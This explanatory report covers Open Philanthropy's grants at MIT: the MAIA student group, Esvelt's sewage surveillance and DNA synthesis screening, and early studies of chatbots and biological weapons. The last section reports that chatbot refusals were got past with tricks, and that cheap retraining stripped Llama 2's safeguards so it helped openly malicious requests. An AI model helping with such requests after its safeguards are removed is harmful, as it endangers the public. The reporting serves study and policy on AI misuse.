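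Other students go from MAIA to an MIT laboratory. ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows* describes Isha Agarwal, an undergraduate who became interested in AI safety through MAIA. Agarwal then joined Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group to study jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

Early projects were mostly for practice. In 2022 the organisers matched 20 students with research mentors, and one of them later wrote that most of the value came from learning skills. He had told students that some of the projects he suggested were unlikely to be useful for alignment.

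MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) reports over 300 active members, over 1,300 people in its Slack workspace and 43 papers by members and alumni, but its page in the university's club directory shows only 127 members. The two membership figures may cover different people, since MAIA also admits students from other universities and independent researchers. MAIA names OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the places where members and alumni have worked. No figures were found on how many people finish the course each year or what share of them take jobs in AI safety, so it is impossible to tell whether these careers are typical.

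### Who pays for MAIA

Open Philanthropy's $612,470 grant to CBAI for MAIA dates from December 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, which doesn't state how long the grant runs. Several other grants to CBAI helped MIT students, including two for bootcamps and student research listed in Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*.

| Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
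|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $284,629 | Bootcamps, and student research at Harvard and MIT | Longterm Wiki |
| March 2023 | $387,741 | Outreach and teaching, including the Harvard and MIT groups | Longterm Wiki |
| — | $143,751 | Rent for MAIA's office | Open Philanthropy |
| December 2023 | $612,470 | MAIA's operating costs and office space | Good Ventures |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Operating costs of the Harvard and MIT groups | Good Ventures |

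These grants total $2.6 million, of which $756,221 was for MAIA alone. If the two groups split the 2024 grant evenly, MAIA's total would be about $1.34 million, not counting any share of the grants in the first two rows.

CBAI's tax filings record $3.5 million in grants from three funders in 2023 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund and the Good Ventures Foundation together gave $1.1 million. The other $2.4 million came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds, so the filings do not show who recommended it. At least part of it was probably Open Philanthropy's, because its December 2023 and October 2024 grants alone exceed $1.1 million.

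Open Philanthropy also used to pay undergraduates at many universities to organise groups, typically $21 to $27 an hour in the United States. It stopped accepting new applications for these stipends after 2024. According to Open Philanthropy (2024), organisers it surveyed said that the money made them more motivated and that they worked longer hours, but that other students often viewed it mildly or moderately negatively. One commenter, Habryka, objected that the funder was giving up cost-effective grants to look frugal. Another worried that only students with family money could now afford to volunteer. Open Philanthropy continued to fund group expenses, graduate organisers and full-time staff.

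On 22 July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its whole programme for university groups and handed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit that trains and advises student organisers. It said that organisers needed more active support than it could give. The change of funder was partly nominal, since Open Philanthropy had recommended $886,285 to Kairos in October 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project*.

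MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) seems to have kept its old arrangement. In 2026 its *About MAIA* still names Coefficient Giving as the group's funder. Organisations with full-time staff can apply to Coefficient Giving directly, according to the funder's *University Group Funding*, and CBAI probably qualifies. However, no grant for MAIA after October 2024 is known, and the group also asks the public for donations.

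### The dispute over funded student groups

The best-known criticism is a Washington Post story that also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). It reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a pipeline of people to fight rogue AI, and that safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses, including MIT. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, said the conversation had been "hijacked" from harms that AI already causes, such as racist mortgage algorithms. Paul Edwards, who taught a Stanford course on human extinction, complained that students were relying on online forums instead of expert review.

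Most of the reporting was about Stanford, where the student organiser Gabriel Mukobi had written about "funneling" promising recruits through a pipeline. He also planned to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", which is hard to reconcile with open inquiry.

In 2022 the MIT and Harvard organisers recruited students through friends and advanced mathematics and computing classes. They presented alignment more as technically interesting than as ethically important, and introduced the most enthusiastic and most skilled students to professionals. Guests at their retreats came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, and several students said afterward that they were significantly more likely to pursue careers in the field.

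MAIA is at least open about its position, calling itself "an MIT club for people worried about human extinction due to AI". Its faculty adviser is Max Tegmark, FLI's co-founder. The topics it lists for the course do not include harms such as biased software or the case against extinction risk, although discussion leaders may well raise both.

Mukobi told the Post that he understood why some people found the movement cultish, but that the problem seemed really important. The MIT organisers do not appear to have responded to the story. They might have pointed to a debate they hosted, described in their 2022 account, on whether research on RLHF does more good than harm. The debate shows disagreement within the group, though among people who already took AI risk seriously.

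In a longer reply, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson argued that biased algorithms and rogue AI both arise when systems do not behave as their programmers intended, and that rogue AI had attracted too little attention. The point about causes is fair, but it doesn't answer the complaint about attention, because students who spend a term on one problem have less time for the other.

An employee added, in a comment on *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, that less than 5% of the half billion had gone to student activities. The employee put a typical group's budget at about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for software and $3,000 for a retreat, or about $7,500 in total. The grant for MIT's group, MAIA, five months later was about 80 times as much.

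Critics on the political right later joined the attack. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, denounced a "doomer industrial complex". Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied in Fortune (2025) that the organisations involved were much less uniform than Sacks claimed. By April 2026, political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump were accusing the AI safety community of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, in which Moskovitz was an early investor. Coefficient Giving declined to comment to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

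### Recruitment or persuasion

MAIA might mostly find students who already worry about AI and help them act on that concern, or it might change what students believe. Attendance figures and lists of employers would look the same either way.

Comparing opinions at the start and end of the course would not settle the question either, because so many people leave. Suppose that 130 students enroll and 65 of them consider extinction the most important risk from AI. Sixty finish, and 48 of those hold that view. The share has risen from 50% to 80%, but this could happen without anyone changing their mind if more of the skeptics dropped out. The organisers would have to survey the same people before and after, including those who dropped out.

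Even then, some students might have become more worried just from reading the news. A lottery for places would deal with that. With 230 applicants and 130 places, the organisers could compare those who got in with the 100 who did not. If about half of the students hold the view in question, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.25/130 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.13

or 13 percentage points, assuming that everyone answers. A single term would therefore reveal only a large effect, but several terms together could reveal a smaller one.

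A good course in any subject changes minds, so persuasion isn't necessarily a fault. Evidence that students changed their minds because of which readings were chosen would count against MAIA. To test for this, the organisers could give some sections the usual syllabus and others one with strong replies from critics, then see whether the students reach different conclusions. They sometimes made a similar comparison in 2022, giving different sections different readings to find out which worked better.

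None of this would isolate the effect of the donor's money, which may affect how many people MAIA reaches more than what it teaches. The end of undergraduate stipends allows a partial test. If groups that lost them taught the same syllabus to fewer students, the stipends had been increasing the number of students reached. Paid organisers reported working longer hours in Open Philanthropy's surveys, which weakly supports this, but the surveys did not cover the students they taught.

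## Kevin Esvelt's laboratory: early detection and DNA synthesis screening

Outside AI, Open Philanthropy's main grantee at MIT was Kevin Esvelt's Sculpting Evolution group at the Media Lab. The group received about $4.9 million directly and shared another $890,000 with three other universities. Over time, more of the money went toward stopping pandemics by detecting new viruses in sewage before doctors notice them and by preventing people from buying the DNA of dangerous ones.

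Esvelt trained as a biochemist at Harvard, where he invented a way to evolve useful molecules quickly using viruses that infect bacteria. He then worked on the gene-editing tool CRISPR at Harvard's Wyss Institute, according to MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt*. He is best known for his work on gene drives. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. With a gene drive, it passes the change to nearly all of them, so a few released animals could in principle alter a whole wild population. Esvelt's group has since developed "daisy drives", which are meant to stay local. His work on how one laboratory could change a species gives him an obvious reason to worry about what a careless or malicious laboratory could do.

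### Awards that narrowed to biosecurity

Open Philanthropy's first award, in 2019, was broad enough to cover almost anything the group did. Claire Zabel investigated that grant, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie handled the 2021 renewal. Open Philanthropy limited the renewal to biosecurity and had narrowed the funding's purpose further by 2022.

| Date | Paid to | Amount | Term | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
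| March 2019 | Media Lab | $1,000,000 | 2 years | Global catastrophic risks, global health, animal welfare |
| — | Media Lab | $890,000 | 3 years | Secure screening of DNA synthesis orders |
| March 2021 | Media Lab | $1,000,000 | 2 years | Topics related to biosecurity |
| December 2022 | Media Lab | $2,648,881 | 3 years | Biosecurity, mainly early detection |
| By July 2025 | Media Lab | $264,000 (gift) | — | The group's research and related activities |
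| — | BERI | $451,571 | 2 years | Collaboration with the group |
| — | BERI | $100,000 | — | Support for the group |

The screening award probably dates from about 2020. Open Philanthropy gives no date for it, but the project's first manuscript on cryptography is from that year, according to a publication list from SecureBio, a nonprofit that Esvelt co-founded.

Open Philanthropy has not explained why it dropped global health and animal welfare. The Covid-19 pandemic began between the first two awards to the group, which must have made pandemics look more urgent. The change may also be partly administrative, since a biosecurity programme has little reason to pay for animal welfare. The first two awards were worth $500,000 a year, and the narrower third award was worth about $883,000 a year.

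The laboratory's own research stayed broad. One of its most visible projects is still Mice Against Ticks, an attempt to engineer mice on the island of Nantucket to be immune to Lyme disease, so that ticks can no longer catch it from them. The 2025 gift also loosened the funding terms again, because Open Philanthropy specified no topic beyond the group's own research. But the gift was only $264,000, which would have lasted less than four months at the rate of the 2022 award. That is exactly $240,000 plus the 10% overhead that Open Philanthropy allows universities, so somebody may have budgeted it like an ordinary grant.

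The total sent through the nonprofit BERI is uncertain because a $100,000 award may be counted twice. Open Philanthropy combines four grants totaling $451,571 in one entry, and Good Ventures lists the same four at the same total. Open Philanthropy lists the $100,000 separately and describes it as following support from November 2021. That earlier support is most likely the beginning of the four-grant entry, in which case the two entries do not overlap and BERI received $551,571. But Open Philanthropy revised the four-grant total in March 2023 and could have included the $100,000 then. All the awards in the table come to $6.35 million, or $6.25 million if the four-grant total already includes the $100,000.

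BERI's freedom from university procedures is probably more useful to the laboratory than BERI's share of the budget suggests, because the laboratory wants to start new organisations as well as publish papers.

### Looking for unknown viruses in sewage

Most disease surveillance depends on a sick person seeing a doctor, the doctor ordering the right test, and a laboratory reporting the result. Testing sewage avoids these steps, because people shed many viruses into it whether or not they feel ill. Scientists first identified poliovirus in sewage in 1939, and many health agencies now monitor wastewater for influenza and SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19.

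These programmes mostly use a test called qPCR, which detects a genetic sequence chosen in advance. It is cheap and sensitive, but it cannot find a virus that nobody has thought to look for. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads whatever DNA or RNA is in the sample. The sequencing machine produces millions or billions of short sequences called reads, which software compares with known genomes. To recognize something completely new, analysts can look for sequences that become steadily more common from week to week, as a spreading virus's sequences would.

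The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a joint effort of Esvelt's laboratory and SecureBio, set out to build such a warning system. Its first problem was that sewage contains very little of any one human virus. In the datasets the project examined, all human-infecting viruses together made up 2.5 to 18 of every million sequencing reads. Most of the rest came from bacteria and other things that live in sewers.

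The project needed to know how large a share of the reads a new virus would have at a given stage of an outbreak. At the start it had only a rough estimate for SARS-CoV-2 from a single paper, as it explains in SecureBio's *Predicting Virus Relative Abundance in Wastewater*. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, made a much more careful estimate. They defined RA(1%) as the share of reads that come from a virus when 1% of the population catches it in a week. For smaller outbreaks the share falls in proportion, so

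expected virus reads = total reads × RA(1%) × (weekly incidence / 1%).

Suppose RA(1%) is one in ten million. A billion reads will then contain about 100 from the virus in a week when 1% of people catch it, about ten when 0.1% do, and about one when 0.01% do. With an average of one, the sample will contain no reads from the virus about 37% of the time by chance alone.

A monitoring programme can add up the reads it collects week after week. If it needs K reads of a virus before it raises an alarm, and wants to do so by the time a share C of the population has ever caught the virus, then to a good approximation

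reads needed each week = (K / RA(1%)) × (1% / C).

This formula does not include the speed of the outbreak. A faster virus reaches any given share of the population sooner, but by then the programme has collected about the same number of reads from it. Speed still matters a great deal after detection, because it determines how much time people have to respond.

### What an early warning would cost

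Grimm and colleagues took 481 samples from four published wastewater studies and matched them with estimates of how many people in each area had each of 11 viruses at the time. Three studies sequenced RNA from sewage in California and Ohio, and the fourth sequenced DNA from sewage in Copenhagen. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the effect of local infection rates from everything else that might change a virus's share of the sequencing reads.

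How easily a virus could be detected varied widely by dataset and by virus. For SARS-CoV-2, RA(1%) was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ in the best American dataset and 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the worst, more than 600 times lower. If 1% of people caught the virus in a week, a billion reads would contain about 240 from it in the best dataset and probably none in the worst. The likely reasons include how much rainwater and farm runoff enters the sewers, how long the sewage takes to arrive, and how the laboratory prepares it. Norovirus, a stomach bug that spreads through feces, was far easier to find than SARS-CoV-2.

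The researchers converted these shares into yearly costs for one site sampled once a week, with an alarm at 100 reads. In the columns below, each of the three American datasets is labeled with the name of its original study's first author. The percentages are the share of people who would have been infected before the alarm.

| Virus and method | Alarm at | Rothman | Crits-Christoph | Spurbeck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
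| Norovirus, untargeted | 1% | $52,200 | $86,800 | $141,000 |
| Norovirus, untargeted | 0.01% | $141,000 | $144,000 | $5.91 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, untargeted | 1% | $271,000 | $144,000 | $11.8 million |
| SARS-CoV-2, untargeted | 0.01% | $7.87 million | $1.98 million | Over $1 billion |
| SARS-CoV-2, enriched | 1% | $101,000 | $69,100 | — |
| SARS-CoV-2, enriched | 0.01% | $287,000 | $69,100 | — |

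In a city of a million people, an alarm at 1% comes after 10,000 people have caught the virus, and an alarm at 0.01% comes after 100. Infections have to double 6.6 times to grow from 100 to 10,000, so if they double every week, the more sensitive system gives more than six weeks of extra warning. Based on the Rothman data, the added sensitivity would cost an extra $7.6 million a year at a single site, a large expense for a health department but very small compared with the cost of a pandemic.

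The 2022 award to MIT, at about $883,000 a year, could not have paid for one site that sensitive to a virus like SARS-CoV-2 without enrichment. It makes more sense as funding to study whether and how to build such a system. The estimates count laboratory processing and sequencing but leave out much of what a real system would need, including people to examine suspicious results and persuade officials to act on them.

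In enrichment, the laboratory adds molecular probes that pull out the genetic material of chosen viruses, in this case about 40 that infect the airways. The probes raised the adjusted share of SARS-CoV-2 65-fold in one dataset and 750,000-fold in the other, and nobody knows why the two differ so much. At the 0.01% level, the probes cut the yearly cost by a factor of more than 20.

But a panel of probes works best on viruses its designers expected. Norovirus was not on this panel, and its share fell by a factor of five in one enriched dataset and rose by a factor of 25 in the other. The low costs in the last two rows are therefore less reassuring for a donor who mainly fears an engineered or unknown virus than for a health agency that wants to track next winter's flu.

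The data were also thin in places. Influenza did not appear in any of the untargeted samples, so the model could only put an upper limit on its share. Counting 100 reads as detection is also optimistic for a new virus, because reads are much more informative when they can be matched to a known genome.

Later work has partly answered the doubts about feasibility. Researchers sequenced wastewater for 78 consecutive weeks, at about a billion reads per sample, and found SARS-CoV-2, noroviruses and influenza, along with less expected viruses such as influenza C and H5N1 bird flu. The observatory, now called SecureBio Detection, has extended the method to pooled nasal swabs and used it to assess a possible national monitoring system for the United States, according to SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe*.

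In the sensitivity study's funding statement, Grimm and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for a gift to SecureBio and the Musk Foundation for a gift to MIT. According to that statement, then, Elon Musk's foundation paid for MIT's part in the programme's best-known result. The $2.6 million that Open Philanthropy gave MIT for early detection may have paid for other parts of the programme, such as laboratory work.

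### Checking orders for dangerous DNA

Screening DNA orders is supposed to stop some outbreaks from starting, whereas early detection helps once a virus is spreading. Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies that assemble it from chemicals. Genetic material that cost $300,000 in 2002 now costs less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the American think tank IFP. Some companies check what their customers order. The usual software looks for sequences that resemble those of a dangerous organism, but harmless relatives often have similar sequences, so the software raises many false alarms that an expert has to review.

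Esvelt's group worked with cryptographers at several universities on a different approach to screening, which grew into the SecureDNA project. The project's software cuts each DNA order into short overlapping windows and looks for exact matches in a database of windows from hazardous genes. SecureDNA lists Esvelt and the computer scientist Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing as corresponding authors on an early paper about the method.

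An order of L bases, the chemical letters of DNA, contains L − k + 1 windows of length k. A 1,000-base order therefore has 971 windows of 30 bases. Since each position can hold one of four bases, there are 4³⁰ possible windows of that length, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. If DNA were random and the database held a billion entries, the expected number of accidental matches for the whole order would be

971 × 10⁹ / (1.15 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 0.0000008

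or about one false alarm in 1.2 million orders. Real DNA is far from random, because related organisms share long stretches of it. The developers therefore removed any window that also appears in a known harmless gene.

If the database held only the original sequences, exact matching would miss altered genes, which often still work after small changes. The system therefore predicts many of the variants that would still function and adds them to the database. It also protects fragments that the developers chose at random from important parts of each hazard. As the MIT Media Lab explains, someone trying to get a dangerous order through cannot know which fragments the database protects.

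### How well it works

The developers tested the method on M13, a virus that infects bacteria and is harmless to people. They protected nine windows of its genome and invited a "red team" to act as attackers and design altered versions that would escape the screen. The team made up to 21,000 attempts on each window, and the researchers measured how well the altered viruses still worked. This is a good test because an altered sequence that escapes the screen is dangerous only if it still works.

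*Random adversarial threshold search enables automated DNA screening* estimates from its results that a database built in the same way for regulated pathogens would block 99.999% of functional attacks. Gretton, Wang and colleagues (2024) retitled a later version *Exact-match search with functional variant prediction enables automated DNA screening*.

A figure that high is plausible because a dangerous gene contains many protected windows and a single match is enough to stop the order. If each of five windows independently missed one attempt in ten, all five would miss only one attempt in 100,000, so the screen would block 99.999% of attempts. But the misses may not be independent. The estimate also applies results from a bacterial virus to pathogens that the team could not safely test in the same way, so the claim that the screen is very hard to beat has better support than the exact percentage.

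A company choosing a screening tool cares about false alarms at least as much as missed hazards, because each false alarm delays a paying customer. The developers therefore also ran the system on 67 million bases of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers, and examined every gene it flagged. In separate trials, they tested it on sequences from all the species on the control lists of the United States, Europe and the Australia Group, a set of governments that coordinate their export controls on biological and chemical materials.

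Screening cannot detect a hazard that is missing from its list. The developers expect lists of known sequences to become less complete as protein design advances, and they suggest that companies keep encrypted records of past orders so that investigators can check them later.

### Hiding both the order and the hazard list

Drug developers do not want an outside screening service to see their designs. The service cannot share its database with them either, because a list of hazards and their working variants would help people who want to cause harm. SecureDNA's cryptography lets a company check whether an order matches the list without either side seeing the other's data.

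A standard way to do this uses powers and remainders. The software turns each window into a number h, and computers called keyservers hold a secret number k. The hazard database stores each hazardous window's number raised to the power k, rather than the window itself. To check an order, the company's software picks a random number r and sends the keyservers hʳ. They raise this to the power k and send it back. The software then undoes the effect of r, which leaves hᵏ, and checks whether the database contains that value.

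It works with very small numbers too. Let h = 3, k = 5 and r = 4, and after every step keep only the remainder from dividing by 23.

| Step | Calculation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Company hides its window | 3⁴ | 12 |
| Keyservers apply the secret | 12⁵ | 18 |
| Company removes r | 18³ | 13 |
| Check: the secret applied directly | 3⁵ | 13 |

Raising to the power 3 undoes raising to the power 4 because 4 × 3 = 12, and the remainders of powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps. The keyservers receive the number 12, which could have come from almost any window with a suitable choice of r. The database receives 13, which nobody can trace back to a window without the secret. Real systems use numbers too large for anyone to work backward by trying every possibility.

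The arrangement would fail if someone stole k, so SecureDNA divides it among several keyservers. Suppose k is the value of a straight line at 0, and one server holds the line's value at 1, which is 7, while another holds its value at 2, which is 9. A thief would learn nothing about k from one of these numbers, but could use both to calculate it as 2 × 7 − 9 = 5. The servers can combine their answers to a query without reconstructing k.

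In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found weaknesses in the engineering around the system's cryptography. SecureDNA fixed the main weakness in version 1.1.0.

Some customers have good reasons to order dangerous sequences. A laboratory developing a poultry vaccine, for example, may need DNA from the most harmful strains of bird flu. Its biosafety officer can sign a digital exemption for those strains, which the laboratory submits with its order. The system notifies the officer and the head of the laboratory whenever someone uses the exemption.

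### Who uses it

Sherman and colleagues report that the SecureDNA Foundation, a Swiss nonprofit, launched the system in late 2022. The foundation charges nothing for it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *List of Companies and Available Tools to Assist Providers and Manufacturers* gives the system's minimum length for flagging a match as 30 base pairs. One commercial product can also go down to 30, but most of the other tools listed start at 50.

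The number of companies that use SecureDNA to screen their daily orders is not public. Several companies supplied data for the tests but stayed anonymous, and their participation doesn't show that they use the system routinely. IFP opposes publishing lists of the companies that screen because malicious customers could read them too, which is a reasonable concern. But because of this secrecy, outsiders can't tell how much of the world's synthetic DNA the system checks, which is the figure a donor would most want to know.

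*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known DNA providers have publicly identifiable screening. IFP counts about 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States. It reports that voluntary screening has not reached enough of these companies after two decades of encouragement.

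Screening may achieve very little if only some companies do it. In a model that IFP built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% made hardly any difference to a determined attacker. The benefits grew quickly only beyond 50% or 60%, and IFP wants 80% of companies to screen by 2030. If the model is roughly right, a free tool that persuades a few more conscientious companies to screen each year does almost no good until a law requires the rest to do so.

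By June 2026, proposals for mandatory screening were before lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and New Zealand, and the British government had named it a priority. SecureDNA may matter most to that debate, because companies will find it much harder to argue that a requirement would ruin them when an accurate tool is free and keeps their customers' designs private. IFP makes a similar argument about free screening tools in general.

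IFP also thinks that checking sequences has become the easy part of screening. Verifying that a customer is legitimate costs more. By one estimate, it costs $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 when AI does much of the work. SecureDNA's exemptions help with customers whose biosafety officers take part in the system, but they do not help a company assess a new customer with no such officer. Open Philanthropy therefore helped to solve the problem of checking sequences at a modest price, but verifying customers depends more on legislation and paperwork than on cryptography.

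The link between the funding and the result is clearer here than for wastewater. SecureDNA's developers credit Open Philanthropy with supporting MIT, Aarhus University and SecureBio. Even if MIT had kept the entire $890,000, it would have received less than $300,000 a year, hardly enough for two or three researchers, so other donors evidently paid for much of the work.

### Other money, and tenure

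For the screening project, those other donors included the Aphorism Foundation and Effective Giving, which both funded MIT. An anonymous philanthropist in mainland China paid for the work at Tsinghua. The team took no government money, so that no country would suspect the system of serving another's interests. That rule is sensible for software that needs customers in both China and the United States, but it meant that only private donors could pay for this part of Esvelt's work.

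His laboratory has received federal money for other work. The National Science Foundation gave him its award for early-career researchers in 2020. That year the MIT Media Lab also reported that two of its Covid-19 projects had won RAPID grants, which are fast federal awards for urgent research, but it is unclear whether either project was Esvelt's.

MIT gave Esvelt tenure from 1 July 2026. The MIT Media Lab's announcement, *Kevin Esvelt Granted Tenure*, praises both his ecological engineering and his biosecurity work, including research on whether AI systems give out information about biological weapons. Tenure normally means a permanent post that a university can end only for serious cause or in a financial emergency. Esvelt, who spends much of his time warning that parts of his field are dangerous, can now take up an unpopular subject or fall out with a donor without risking his job.

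The group recruits technicians, postdoctoral researchers, research scientists and operations staff, according to the MIT Media Lab, and even a tenured professor generally has to raise the money for such posts. If the 2022 award ran on schedule, it ended around December 2025, seven months before Esvelt's tenure took effect. The $264,000 gift is the only later Open Philanthropy award to the laboratory that is publicly known. Esvelt may have other donors whose support is not public. Without them, he would keep his professorship but have far fewer people to work with.

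## Experiments on whether AI helps people make biological weapons

AI models now outscore most virologists on written questions about laboratory work, but the largest trial in a real laboratory found no significant benefit for beginners. This research began with two small studies at MIT in 2023. Kevin Esvelt, who was already working on sewage monitoring and DNA screening, wanted to know whether chatbots would increase the number of people who could make a dangerous virus. Open Philanthropy paid for part of this early work, and a critic soon accused it of buying evidence for a risk it already believed in.

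### An hour with chatbots

In spring 2023 a class at MIT spent an hour testing whether chatbots could help someone without scientific training to cause a pandemic. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) describes three groups of three or four people, none with a technical background in the life sciences. Anyone with graduate training in science did not take part. Each group had one computer for chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4, which was limited to 25 questions. They could also use search engines on their own devices.

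The groups got the names of four candidate viruses, a general account of how scientists obtain such viruses, and pointers to published methods. Two groups met occasional refusals and used well-known tricks to get past them, while the third met none.

Soice and colleagues called this a "qualitative classroom exercise" and acknowledged that they kept no detailed records and relied on what each group reported at the end of the hour. They thought none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic. One would certainly spread if released, but they considered it out of reach for non-scientists, and the chatbots had missed an essential requirement for making it. The researchers still predicted that chatbots would make pandemic viruses widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified some. The exercise can't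 support that prediction, because nobody in the class tried to do any of the work.

They recommended that outside specialists test large models before release and that all DNA companies screen their orders. They also wanted developers to leave the most dangerous biology papers out of their training data, and estimated that these were less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research.

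### Whether Open Philanthropy paid for the class

The exercise took place in a course called Safeguarding the Future. MIT Media Lab's *Spring 2023 Media Arts and Sciences Course List* (2023) lists Esvelt and the journalist Michael Specter, a co-author of the study, as its teachers that term. The $85,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended in November 2021 was for two MIT courses, one that Specter would teach with Esvelt and a seminar for science journalism fellows.

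Open Philanthropy's grant entries name neither course. But its website hosts Specter's syllabus for a science-writing class, *Writing about Risk in an Era without Boundaries*, which lists him as the only teacher. Safeguarding the Future is therefore almost certainly the course that he taught with Esvelt and that the $85,000 helped develop.

In September 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $110,000 for Specter to teach two courses, and said its earlier award had supported "the same courses". The new award probably covered the spring 2023 class, which was the next one and included the exercise. A third award of $60,000 in September 2023 brought his total to $255,000.

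Open Philanthropy paid for the course in which the experiment took place, a looser connection than a research grant, and there is no sign that it asked for the experiment. It had invited applications for courses on subjects close to its grantmaking, and teachers could spend the money on summer salaries, relief from other teaching, graduate assistants and guest speakers. Its call for applications listed an earlier syllabus of Esvelt's among the examples, so it knew roughly what kind of course he would teach. Soice and colleagues thank members of the class in their acknowledgements and name no funder, though the experiment needed only an hour of class time, which costs very little.

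The course syllabus, MIT's *Safeguarding the Future* (2024), includes classes on surveillance, energy, nuclear weapons, mental health and the treatment of animals. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy was a guest lecturer for the class on AI. Esvelt and Specter left one date open for students to choose the topic, with a note about the "influential result of 2023's class", which very likely means the chatbot exercise.

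### A model without its safeguards

Esvelt's group and SecureBio, the nonprofit he co-founded, next tested an open-weight model. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues recruited 17 people around Boston, from beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants spent one to three hours playing attackers who openly stated their aims. They questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2, the ordinary one and one that other developers had retrained to answer anything. Gopal and colleagues had also trained the second version on virology papers, which made little difference.

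Participants were told to be open about their malicious intent because a model with near-perfect safeguards would refuse any request from a self-declared attacker. The ordinary version could therefore stand in for a well-protected future model, and the retrained version for that same model with its safeguards removed. Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instructions strictly. The ordinary version refused almost all of their openly malicious requests, while the retrained one nearly always tried to help.

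No participant obtained all the information they would have needed, though one came close. False answers and invented references wasted a good deal of the participants' time. Gopal and colleagues could extract everything from the model in under an hour, but unlike a beginner, they had a list of correct answers, which they had drawn up themselves, so they could ignore the model's mistakes.

The study's best-supported finding is that removing safeguards is cheap. The retraining cost about $200, whereas Gopal and colleagues estimated that renting the computing power to train the original model would cost $3 million to $6 million. The later experiments by Stephen Casper and others support this finding, since 16 steps of retraining undid the best "unlearning" methods.

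Gopal and colleagues went much further, concluding that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" they were. They wanted developers who release weights to be liable for any resulting catastrophe and to carry insurance against it. But their conclusion is a forecast about future models, and the experiment tested only one model, from 2023. The conclusion also looks too sweeping now, because a safeguard that Esvelt's group had recommended a few months earlier, filtering the training data, later withstood thousands of steps of retraining in work by Casper and colleagues.

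The acknowledgements say that "Funding was provided by Open Philanthropy." They do not name a specific award or say whether the money went to MIT or SecureBio.

### The missing comparison

Neither study had a group that used only a search engine. That matters because participants were looking for information that was already public. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher who shared the concern about AI, wrote in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) that it was an "open question" whether chatbots taught such subjects better than search engines.

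What a policymaker needs to know is

added risk = P(success with a chatbot and search) − P(success with search alone).

The MIT studies give some evidence about what people can learn with a chatbot, but none about what they would have learned without one. For example, if 6 of 17 participants had learned something alarming from a chatbot, but the same number would have learned it from a search engine, the chatbot would have added nothing.

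The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn made this objection at length in *Propaganda or science* (2023). 1a3orn checked the citations about biological risk in a policy paper on open models by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. 1a3orn concluded that the citations rested on statements from Anthropic that outsiders could not verify and on one "experiment" without a control group.

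1a3orn also asked whether knowledge is what stops people. Anyone can read about how atomic bombs work, but very few people can get refined uranium. If practical skill or access to materials is the main obstacle to a biological weapon, a better source of information changes little. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

P(success) = P(learns enough) × P(can carry it out, having learned enough).

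Suppose a chatbot raises a person's chance of learning enough to try making a biological weapon from 50% to 75%. If one in ten informed people could carry out the work, the chance of success rises from 5% to 7.5%. If only one in a thousand could, it rises from 0.05% to 0.075%. The proportional increase is the same, but the absolute increase is a hundred times smaller. Even the smaller increase might matter if enough people tried and each success could kill millions, so the difficulty of the work reduces the risk but may not make it negligible.

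Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this and did not claim that chatbots supply information unavailable elsewhere. They wrote that people use chatbots for things they could look up themselves, because chatbots are quicker and easier, and that "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." Someone who would give up after a day of reading journal articles might keep going with a chatbot to explain the material.

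A co-author of the study replied to 1a3orn in the comments and accepted some of the criticism. The team had discussed including a search-only group but decided against it before the experiment. The co-author agreed that the study did not show that existing open models raised the risk for non-experts, but stood by its warning about later models. The co-author also disputed that a chatbot supplies only book knowledge, arguing that newcomers to a laboratory constantly ask senior colleagues how to check things and that a chatbot might answer those questions too. If so, it would raise both terms of the formula.

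That was a good reply, but nobody had tested it. Researchers first needed to find out whether models could answer such practical questions, and then whether the answers helped beginners in the lab.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

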